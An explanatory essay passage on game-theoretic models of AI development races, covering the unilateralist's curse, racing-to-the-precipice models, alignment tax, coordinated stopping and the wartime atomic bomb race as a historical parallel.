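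A careful developer near the front may also influence the others. The earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states the aim of showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical post on the forum LessWrong, grants that commercial success helps a company influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

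Before acting on this belief, though, A has to compare its risk on the day it would launch with B's. Its 10 percent may assume six more months of testing. If it has to launch before B, and its risk on that date is 25 percent, going first makes everyone less safe. A safer developer could avoid this if it were far enough ahead to finish its tests and still launch first. CA23 interprets Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then spending its lead on safety research, but doubts that the lead would last even a month.

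If B would launch anyway, A's 10 percent risk also adds to B's 20 percent, for a combined risk of 28 percent. B may hurry in response, which would raise its risk above 20 percent.

### When both sides believe it

B may be just as sure that it is the safer developer. Suppose each developer's launch would carry a 20 percent risk of disaster, but each estimates its own risk at 10 percent. Each then expects 40 from going first, when an accurate estimate would give −20. Since 40 is also more than the 0 from a halt, each would launch even if it were certain that the other would wait.

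If A correctly puts its own risk at 20 percent but mistakenly thinks B's is 40 percent, it has a stronger reason to launch before B. It would still prefer that both halt, which is worth 0, to launching, which is worth −20. Distrust of B makes A hurry and may make it doubt B's promises, whereas overconfidence about its own safety makes it turn down even an agreement it could rely on.

In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) observes that each American AI company believes it must develop AI first because no one else would deploy it morally. Bengio replies that no company is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. This objection would hold even if one company were safer than the others. A developer with a 20 percent risk of disaster is safer than one with a 30 percent risk, but both risks are above the 16.7 percent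 that A would accept if B were willing to wait.

The belief can also be hard to correct. Zarkesh (2026) argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, written after leaving Anthropic, that employees who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good see keeping it ahead as altruistic and find compromises on safety easier to justify. The company then has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, since a kinder view would undermine its safety argument for moving fast. The saviour premium gives A the same reason, because it disappears when A's estimates of the two risks are equal.

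This is one former employee's interpretation, and Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with restraint that required sacrifice, including a delay to its next large training run. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals can still favour a general slowdown, as Amodei did in September 2026. An outside observer could test developer A's belief that it is safer than developer B by asking what evidence about B would change A's mind, and whether people with no stake in A also consider it the safer of the two.

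### Whether this is the unilateralist's curse

Tan describes the saviour premium as a formal version of the *unilateralist's curse*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduced the term for situations in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for everyone and acts if it estimates that the action's value is positive. The estimates are right on average but contain independent random errors, so a harmful action will be taken if even one member overestimates its value by enough.

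In Bostrom and colleagues' model, suppose that the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of it have a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly act 16 percent of the time. With N people, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84^N, which is about 50 percent for four people and 58 percent for five. They give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

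The saviour premium differs from the curse in three ways. The premium exists only because A thinks the value of a launch depends on who launches, whereas in the curse the action's value is the same whoever takes it. Someone under the curse believes the action is good, but A may believe every launch is bad and go only because it expects a worse one from B. The curse can also arise without self-interest or bias, while A has a prize to win and a motive to overrate its own safety. Tan's equation therefore describes a motive for preemption that A could have even if nobody had made an error.

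The *winner's curse* applies when developers decide whether any launch is safe enough yet. In an auction, the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, if five developers independently estimate the danger of similar systems, the first to launch has probably underestimated it. The problem grows with the number of developers, even if each is well-meaning and unbiased.

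The unilateralist's curse also applies to a halt that works only if every developer observes it. Bostrom and colleagues include cases in which any one member of a group can spoil what the others are trying to do. If each of three developers has an independent 16 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a halt is harmful, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 40 percent.

One historical case combines the unilateralist's curse with fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that the German threat had been smaller than it seemed.

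A careful decision-maker can correct for the curse by asking what it would believe if it knew its estimate was the most favourable in the group. In one version of the model, where true values vary as widely as the errors, the best rule is for each person to act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, argues on similar grounds against treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, even rational ones.

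For A, this means treating B's restraint as evidence. If B has a similar system and has not launched it, B may have noticed a danger that A missed. The inference is weaker in a race than in the original model, because B may simply not be ready. Extra caution also works only if the others are cautious too, because if A raises its standard while B does not, B will launch first.

Bostrom and colleagues therefore also propose that the group decide together, for example by majority vote. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

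## How to work out how much safety is given up for speed

In the earlier examples, each developer's risk was fixed. In practice, A can lower its risk by testing for longer, or raise it by moving engineers from testing to capability work. How much safety A gives up depends on how close B is and how much worse off A would be if B won.

### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this choice in *Racing to the precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. The losers build nothing, so their safety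 levels do not affect the risk.

A team that wins the race safely gets 1. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* toward that rival. A disaster leaves every team with 0. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Enmity in this sense does not require hostility. If A and B each lose 500 in a disaster, winning is 90 better than coming second and 600 better than a disaster, so e is 90/600, or 0.15. A worse disaster lowers e because the gap between the prizes is then relatively smaller.

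The model puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a capability lead can be converted into time. If taking every precaution delays a developer by ten months compared with taking none, a capability lead of 0.12 is a lead of 1.2 months.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

Suppose that A leads by Δ and both developers know it. B can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below A's. If B lets A win at safety s, B can expect s(1 − e). If B overtakes, it can expect at most s − Δ. B therefore stays behind as long as

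s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

A wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead Δ is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.12 and enmity of 0.15, A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. As in the earlier examples, B can then expect −92 from coming second. To win, B would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.68, which would also give it about −92 (100 × 0.68 − 500 × 0.32), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If A raised its safety to 0.9, B could expect about −32 from winning at just under 0.78, compared with −41 from coming second, so B would overtake and A would lose the race.

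The table gives the risk that A takes, if full precautions cost ten months.

| A's lead | Disaster costs each 100 | Disaster costs each 500 | Disaster costs each 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **0.6 months** | 87% | 60% | 0% |
| **1.2 months** | 73% | 20% | 0% |
| **4 months** | 11% | 0% | 0% |

When A and B are level, each can overtake the other by adding almost no risk, so they keep cutting safety until none is left, and the size of the disaster does not affect the result, as in Tan's model. Once A has a lead, B must accept a substantial extra risk to overtake, so a worse disaster deters it. The 100 percent figure is not a forecast, because the model assumes that the teams cannot stop and that the slightest edge in score decides the race for certain.

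A larger lead can also increase the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* covers states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a larger gap between the rivals raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's (2023) summary of this research in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*.

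### More teams, more enmity and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut costs it ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

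s = μ/(en),

and if μ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety. More rivals make a team less careful because it wins less often, so it less often suffers from its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams cut safety the most. A team that almost never wins loses almost nothing by taking risks, and stronger teams must also cut some safety to keep their scores above it. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

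The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the overall risk of disaster, with μ set at 2. On the scale used above, the most capable team possible is 20 months ahead of the least capable.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
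| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. A higher μ also reduces it, because giving up safety rarely changes who wins when teams differ widely in capability. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward technical approaches in which taking risks brings little reward.

"Racing to the Precipice" reports the surprising result that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. If μ is 1 instead of 2, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 run a 56 percent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42 percent risk when both know everything. If μ is 4, the risks are 5 and 12 percent. When teams know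 only their own capability, a dangerous winner emerges only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ rises, whereas when capabilities are public, a dangerous winner can emerge whenever the top two teams are close.

Adding teams can lower the risk when knowledge is private. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. With public knowledge, the same change raises the risk from 12 to 27 percent.

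These results about knowledge depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced it with one in which luck also affects who wins. They call a race more *decisive* when a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are public, rivals who are far apart compete less, but rivals who are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races with high enmity. In less decisive races, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, because cutting safety gives too small an advantage even when the rivals are level.

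Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of discovering that a rival is close. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower made the American programme urgent, and the United States launched a satellite within four months. The case is better evidence that such a discovery causes haste than that it reduces safety.

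They also let the loser run dangerous tests before the race ends. Each team's precautions then protect everyone less, relative to how much they slow the team down, so each team takes fewer. When enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, counting the loser's safety as much as the winner's halves safety compared with counting only the winner's.

For AI laboratories, the analyst has to judge how strongly extra work affects who wins before recommending secrecy or openness. News that a rival is close is dangerous if an extra month of work nearly guarantees first place. It does less harm if discovery depends heavily on luck, and news of a wide gap can then calm both sides.

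### When speed and safety share one budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budget. Resources put into speed raise a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and resources put into safety lower the risk of "doom" but delay arrival. In this model, dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

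A simplified version of their problem, based on the effort calculation for A and B, shows why. Suppose a developer that puts all its resources into speed has a hazard rate of reaching AGI of 0.1 a year, and its AGI carries a 20 percent risk of disaster. If it puts half its resources into speed, both numbers halve. The prizes are still 100 and 10, each developer loses 500 in a disaster, and the discount rate is 0.1 a year.

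At a risk of r, winning is worth 100 − 600r. Each developer moves resources into speed until

100 − 1,200r = V,

where V is the value of still being in the race. The risk counts twice because a developer that shifts more resources to speed bears the danger of the extra chance it gains and also makes its existing chance of winning more dangerous. Each new rival lowers V, since a developer becomes less likely to win but suffers from a disaster whoever causes it. When V is lower, winning now is worth more by comparison, so r rises.

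| Developers | Share of resources for speed | Risk of disaster | Average payoff to each when AGI arrives | Risk if each had ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 40% | 7.9% | 11 | 7.3% |
| **3** | 43% | 8.6% | −7 | 9.0% |
| **5** | 49% | 9.7% | −23 | 10.6% |

Each developer in the table has the same resources, so five have more in total than two. If five developers had to share the resources of two, they would still put 46 percent into speed instead of 40.

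Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a *critical market size* at which a firm's expected payoff from the arrival of AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms in larger markets race anyway. In the example, the critical size lies between two and three developers. With three, each loses 7 on average when somebody reaches AGI, so all three would prefer that nobody did. But a developer that put nothing into speed would give up its chance of winning the 100 and still face the disasters its rivals might cause. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. The article suggests that this is why some heads of AI companies warn publicly about the technology while investing billions in it.

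The critical size also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of disaster. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. With two developers, its arrival is worth 11 to each, so an earlier arrival raises V. Each developer then has less to gain from winning immediately and moves some resources to safety. With three or more, the arrival of AGI has a negative value on average, so an earlier arrival lowers V. Each developer then has more to gain from winning immediately and moves resources to speed. Extra resources therefore lower the risk when there are few developers and raise it when there are many. A restriction on computing power could likewise help or harm, depending on the number of developers.

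The effect is small in the example, where multiplying resources by ten changes the risk by less than one percentage point. The example also assumes that safety depends on the share of resources devoted to it. If the absolute amount mattered, extra resources would improve safety more, and the switch would come at a larger number of developers.

### Safety work that money cannot hurry

Some safety work takes time however much money it gets, so a developer's budget does not show everything the developer gives up for speed. *Against racing to AGI* argues, for example, that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have only half as long to use each system for safety research before a more capable one arrives.

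In Gan's main scenario, three laboratories normally devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research, but half of what they learn about safety comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. Raising the share to 25 percent at every laboratory speeds up this learning by about 60 percent. But if the laboratories keep racing, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule. A laboratory that advertises a large safety budget may therefore still be giving up a great deal of safety.

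### Whether safety really costs speed

Armstrong et al. and Bueno de Mesquita et al. both assume that a developer gets ahead by giving up safety. AI researchers call what a developer loses by being safe an *alignment tax* or *safety tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the general performance that a language model loses in safety training, measured by comparing its test scores before and after. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines it more broadly as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of one that isn't.

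The safety tax may sometimes be small or even negative. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but crashed often. Similarly, Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many early customers of Anthropic's model Claude were companies that cared a lot about the model not doing anything unpredictable or making up facts. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that language models went from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing more than 97 percent of them, and that such advances made it possible to release increasingly capable systems to the public. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that safety could also speed up research itself, since developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system in automated research.

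Some safety methods seem to reduce a model's capabilities very little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes improving a model's behaviour by adding synthetic text to the data it first learns from, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for seeking techniques that make models both safer and more capable, but concedes that robust ones do not yet exist in practice.

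A safety method that doesn't lower a model's test scores can still delay its release by months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Customers also reward only the safety they can notice. They will see that a model invents facts or insults people, but they cannot easily see whether it would escape its developer's control once it became more capable. The commercial evidence that safety work puts a company at little disadvantage is therefore much stronger for everyday reliability than for preventing a rare disaster.

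### What changes if the tax is lower

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, let t be the tax, so that a team's score is c − ts. To overtake A, B now has to give up Δ/t of safety, and A can choose

s = Δ/(te).

Halving the tax therefore has the same effect as doubling the lead. If A is 0.06 ahead and enmity is 0.15, halving the tax cuts A's risk from 60 to 20 percent. If the tax is zero or negative, neither developer gains by cutting safety, so both choose complete safety however close they are.

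In a more realistic case, customers reward safety up to a certain level, say 0.6, and every further precaution slows a developer down as before. Two evenly matched rivals would then stop cutting safety at 0.6 instead of 0, which leaves a 40 percent risk. But if A were 0.12 ahead, it would already choose 0.8, and the customers' demands would make no difference. Commercial pressure for safety therefore helps most when a race is close, and it gives developers no reason to take the last and most burdensome precautions.

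A lower tax also changes the effect of cheaper computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, making a system safe becomes harder as its performance rises, and a parameter θ measures how much harder. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them, and a developer doubles both amounts. If θ is 0.5, the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster improve by about 19 percent. If θ is 2, they worsen by about 29 percent, because the extra safety work doesn't make up for the higher performance. With identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the race safer when θ is below 1 and more dangerous when it is above 1.

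Safety that customers pay for may also have an effect that these calculations leave out. A reliable product earns more and attracts more investors, which raises the prize for arriving first. If that prize grows from 100 while the second prize stays at 10, enmity rises too, and each developer becomes more willing to give up the precautions that customers do not notice.

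## How to judge whether a rival would stop if you did

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot stop, but real developers can slow down or stop, and A may want to if B does the same. In the earlier example, the level of risk A would accept fell from 32 to 24 percent when there was an even chance that B would hold back. To use that result, A needs some way to estimate that chance.

### Two countries and two speeds

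*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to limiting risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI first, and each has an even chance if both choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss of c when AGI arrives, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe.

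With prizes of 100 and 10, and a 30 percent chance that the slower side still wins, the expected payoffs are these:

| | B keeps the baseline pace | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the baseline pace** | A 55, B 55 | A 37 − c, B 73 − c |
| **A accelerates** | A 73 − c, B 37 − c | A 55 − c, B 55 − c |

If B keeps the baseline pace, accelerating raises A's expected prize by 18 and costs it c. The dividing cost is therefore 18, or in general

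(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize).

If c is below 18, each side accelerates regardless of what the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 18, the game is a *coordination game*, in which each side wants to do what the other does. There are then two equilibria, one in which both sides keep the baseline pace and one in which both accelerate, and both sides prefer the first.

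The dividing cost is a fifth of the gap of 90 between the prizes because accelerating raises A's chance of winning by only 20 percentage points. If accelerating made A certain to win, the dividing cost would be 45.

When B accelerates, A does better to accelerate too, however large c is, because A will pay c anyway. A's choice therefore depends on q, its estimate of the chance that B will hold back. Accelerating brings A an extra 18 in either case, but it adds to the danger only if B holds back. So A should hold back if

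q × c > 18.

If c is 20, A has to be 90 percent sure that B would stop too. If c is 100, 18 percent is enough. A 20 percent risk of losing 500 in a disaster makes c roughly 100.

This result assumes that one country accelerating is enough to create all the danger. If each accelerating country instead added its own harm of c, accelerating would increase A's losses by c whatever B did. With c above 18, both countries would then keep the baseline pace without having to trust each other. So A should also ask how much danger would remain if only B accelerated.

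Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries agree on the size of c. Suppose A puts it at 30 and B at 10. B will accelerate no matter what A does, and if A knows this, A will accelerate too. For restraint to work, both sides have to believe the danger is large, and each has to know that the other believes it.

### What repetition adds

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. This allows a *grim trigger* strategy, in which each country keeps the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently.

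Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country's pace does not affect its income before then. If A accelerates, it is ahead for only one round before B responds. The head start is worth 18 only if AGI arrives in that round, so its average value is 1.8. But both countries then accelerate until AGI arrives, so A is certain to incur c. The dividing cost therefore falls from 18 to 1.8.

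The threat works only if B notices. If B took six rounds to find out, AGI would have a 47 percent chance of arriving first, and the dividing cost would be 8.4. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer. With a 50 percent chance of AGI in each round, the dividing cost is 9 even if B responds in the next round.

The income a country earns before AGI arrives can matter more than the prize. Suppose each country has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, and a country accelerating alone earns an extra 1 per round until then. On average it collects this extra income nine times, so the dividing cost rises from 18 to 27. A government that considers only what a rival hopes to gain from AGI itself may underestimate the rival's reasons to hurry.

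### How far two firms go before they stop

In the RAND model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do. *Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July 2026 and revised in August, instead models two firms that advance at the same speed and can end the race by stopping. A firm that stops cannot restart, but it keeps earning from the technology it already has. A disaster would permanently end both firms' income, and its hazard rate depends only on the technology of the more advanced firm.

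A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which further progress would raise its income with the hazard rate. If progress would raise its income at a rate of 0.3 a year and the hazard rate is 0.2, it should continue.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology at a rate of 0.3 a year. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year. If the firms always get equal shares, both stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.3, after about 1.0 years. If they agreed to stop together, they would choose that same date.

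Now suppose the more advanced firm gets a larger share. Fudenberg and Koh measure how much larger with a number, γ, which is 0 for equal shares. If γ is 1, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its income at a rate of 0.8 by moving ahead. Of that 0.8, 0.3 comes from better technology and 0.5 comes at the rival's expense. While both firms keep going, neither gains share, but each still has this reason to continue.

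Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the frontier stops between two bounds. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it assumed its rival's technology would stay at its present level. Here that is a hazard rate of 0.8, reached after about 3.5 years. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Such a firm would stop after 1.9 years, when it would have 87 percent of the market and little left to win. A firm facing a more advanced rival has at least as much to gain from going on, so the last firm to stop never does so before the lower bound.

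| | Frontier stops after | Hazard rate by then | Chance of a disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 1.0 years | 0.30 | 22% |
| **Rivalry, lower bound** | 1.9 years | 0.43 | 44% |
| **Rivalry, upper bound** | 3.5 years | 0.80 | 78% |

In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms continue to the upper bound. Each gets half the market, as it would have if both had stopped after a year.

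### Why a visible stop can end the race

Suppose that A stops after 3.5 years and B sees it immediately. B can now raise its income at a rate of at most 0.8, while the hazard rate is 0.8 and rising. Going on alone is no longer worth the danger, so B stops too, without any promise or goodwill. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger as well as its own progress. Neither firm therefore goes past 3.5 years. The same reasoning works for more than two firms. The last one left would stop, so the one before it can expect others to match its stop, and so on back to the first.

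If A stopped after 2 years, B would not stop until about 2.8 years, leaving A with a 31 percent share. The total risk would be lower than if both continued to 3.5 years, but A would lose more from its smaller share than it would gain in safety. So A keeps going, although both firms would be better off if both stopped after 2 years.

To predict whether B would stop too, A has to estimate how much B could gain by continuing after A stopped. B's current speed is a poor guide, because B may be hurrying only to keep up with A.

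The argument also depends on what happens to the danger once the firms stop. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh keep the hazard rate permanently at the highest level it has reached. A firm then cannot make itself safe by stopping, so it weighs extra income only against the danger that further progress would add. In the example with γ at 1, the upper bound disappears. Visible stopping is therefore much more promising when the danger comes from developing new systems than when it comes from systems already in use.

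In another extension, each active firm adds to the danger. If the two firms contributed equally, A's stopping would halve the hazard rate, so B would have less reason to stop too. The upper bound would rise from 3.5 to 5.2 years.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

A rival may not notice for some time that you have stopped. In the meantime, the rival takes some of your income and the danger continues.

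Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a more dangerous race. The hazard rate is a constant 1 a year, so if the race continues, the disaster comes after one year on average. A firm's income grows at a rate of 0.5 while it advances and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 while its rival does. Because the growth rate of 0.5 is below the hazard rate of 1, each firm wants to stop as soon as it knows that the other has. The table shows what firm A's position is worth if A now earns 1 a year and discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

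| What happens | Worth to A |
|---|---|
| **Both stop now** | 10 |
| **A stops, and B notices after a year on average and stops** | 4.7 |
| **Neither ever stops** | 1.18 |
| **A stops, and B never does** | 0.74 |

If B would take more than 15 years on average to notice that A had stopped, A does better by never stopping, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. If B would notice sooner, the race ends in every equilibrium unless disaster comes first. The limit is so long because the race is so deadly that even a small chance of B noticing before the disaster makes stopping worthwhile, provided A is sure B would then stop too.

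With shorter delays, each firm wants to be the second to stop. If news takes a month on average, stopping first is worth 9.1, while waiting is worth 9.6 if the rival has already stopped. But each month in which neither stops lowers each firm's payoff by about 0.6, so holding out for long makes no sense. Fudenberg and Koh show that once news travels fast enough, the firms' average overshoot of the upper bound is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

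### When the rival may never stop

So far A has been sure that B would stop when it saw A stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. They call a firm's confidence that its rival is not this type "trust" in the July version and "perceived rationality" in the August one.

The firms can coordinate either by stopping together on an expected date or by having one stop first and hope that the other will follow. Faster detection has opposite effects on these two methods.

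If A stops first, faster detection helps because B, if it is willing to stop, will follow sooner. If the firms are supposed to stop together, A is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that B has stopped, and faster detection makes this easier. But B is tempted to do the same, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops.

The race in the last table shows the effect. If B never stops, A loses 0.44 by stopping (1.18 minus 0.74). If B does stop on the expected date, A loses 5.4 by waiting for confirmation when news takes three years, and 3.1 when it takes one. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. With a three-year delay, A expects to lose 0.44 by waiting and 0.40 by stopping, so it stops. With a one-year delay, it expects to lose 0.26 by waiting and still 0.40 by stopping, so it waits.

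| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result if trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | 7.5% | 24% | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| **1 year** | 12% | 11% | Neither ever stops |
| **6 months** | 18% | 7.9% | Never stopping is no longer an equilibrium |

At this level of trust, cutting the delay below about 2.3 years makes it impossible to stop together. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

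The top row also shows the three zones of trust that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Below 7.5 percent, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 7.5 and 24 percent, stopping at once and never stopping are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 24 percent, no equilibrium has two willing firms certain to race forever, because either would gain by stopping first.

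Even in the highest zone, success is not guaranteed. Two willing firms may still race forever with a probability of up to

(odds needed to stop first / actual odds)².

In the bottom row, the odds needed are 0.086 and the actual odds are 0.09, so this upper limit is about 90 percent. If the actual odds were twice the odds needed, the limit would be 25 percent. Better monitoring is therefore most useful when it comes with more trust.

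The trust levels required in the table are low only because the race is so dangerous. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, stopping together with a three-year delay would require 38 percent trust instead of 7.5 percent. As in the RAND model, A needs less confidence in B when the disaster they would avoid is worse.

### Knowing how close a rival is

News that a rival has stopped is different from news about how advanced it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied the second kind and found that public knowledge of rivals' progress is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles who wins.

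The change comes well before luck stops affecting who wins. Suppose again that full precautions delay a team by ten months. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous kind once a one-month lead raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the dangers of ignorance about a rival's progress. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But a rival's ignorance can also help prevent a race. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, and its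 secrecy helped it avoid setting off a race.

The missile case supports only part of the argument. Ignorance can explain why the United States hurried before 1961, but the country kept building after it learned that year that it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

A cannot respond to B stopping unless it knows that B has stopped, but it does not always need to know how close B is to winning.

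### The race for the atomic bomb

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany. Germany had largely given up by the end of 1942. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces how the Allies found out.

| Date | What the Allies believed |
|---|---|
| **June 1942** | Arthur Compton, who led the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warns that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 |
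| **End of 1943** | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| **January 1944** | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, refuses to treat the British conclusion as final |
| **June 1944** | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, describes the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense |
| **November 1944** | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the mission investigating the German programme, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
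| **Spring 1945** | The Allies seize German laboratories, materials and scientists, which removes the remaining doubt |

Compton had no intelligence about the German programme when he wrote his warning. He assumed that German scientists knew what American scientists knew, and he was largely right. But the Germans concluded from that knowledge that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The warning also served Compton's own aim of speeding up the American programme.

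Germany also misjudged its rival. Its leading nuclear physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima while in British custody, according to *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995). When Germany stopped, it was not hoping that America would follow, and it did nothing to make its decision visible.

Fear of Germany was only one reason the Americans sped up in 1942. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Extra effort was therefore more likely to be worthwhile, which would have been a reason to hurry even without new fears about Germany.

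How long the Allies took to detect that Germany had stopped depends on the standard of proof. Counting from mid-1942, when Germany lowered the programme's priority, British intelligence took about a year and a half, Goudsmit almost two and a half years, and Groves nearly three. Groves accepted that a German bomb was unlikely, but failing to find a bomb project did not prove that none existed, and he wanted an explanation for repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

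Work on the bomb did not slow down when the German threat faded. Rotblat, who no longer believed in that threat, left on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Wellerstein, no other scientist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, did the same. The CERN Courier reports that few people there questioned whether to continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the resources for a bomb.

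In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives the reasons his colleagues offered for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that even these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

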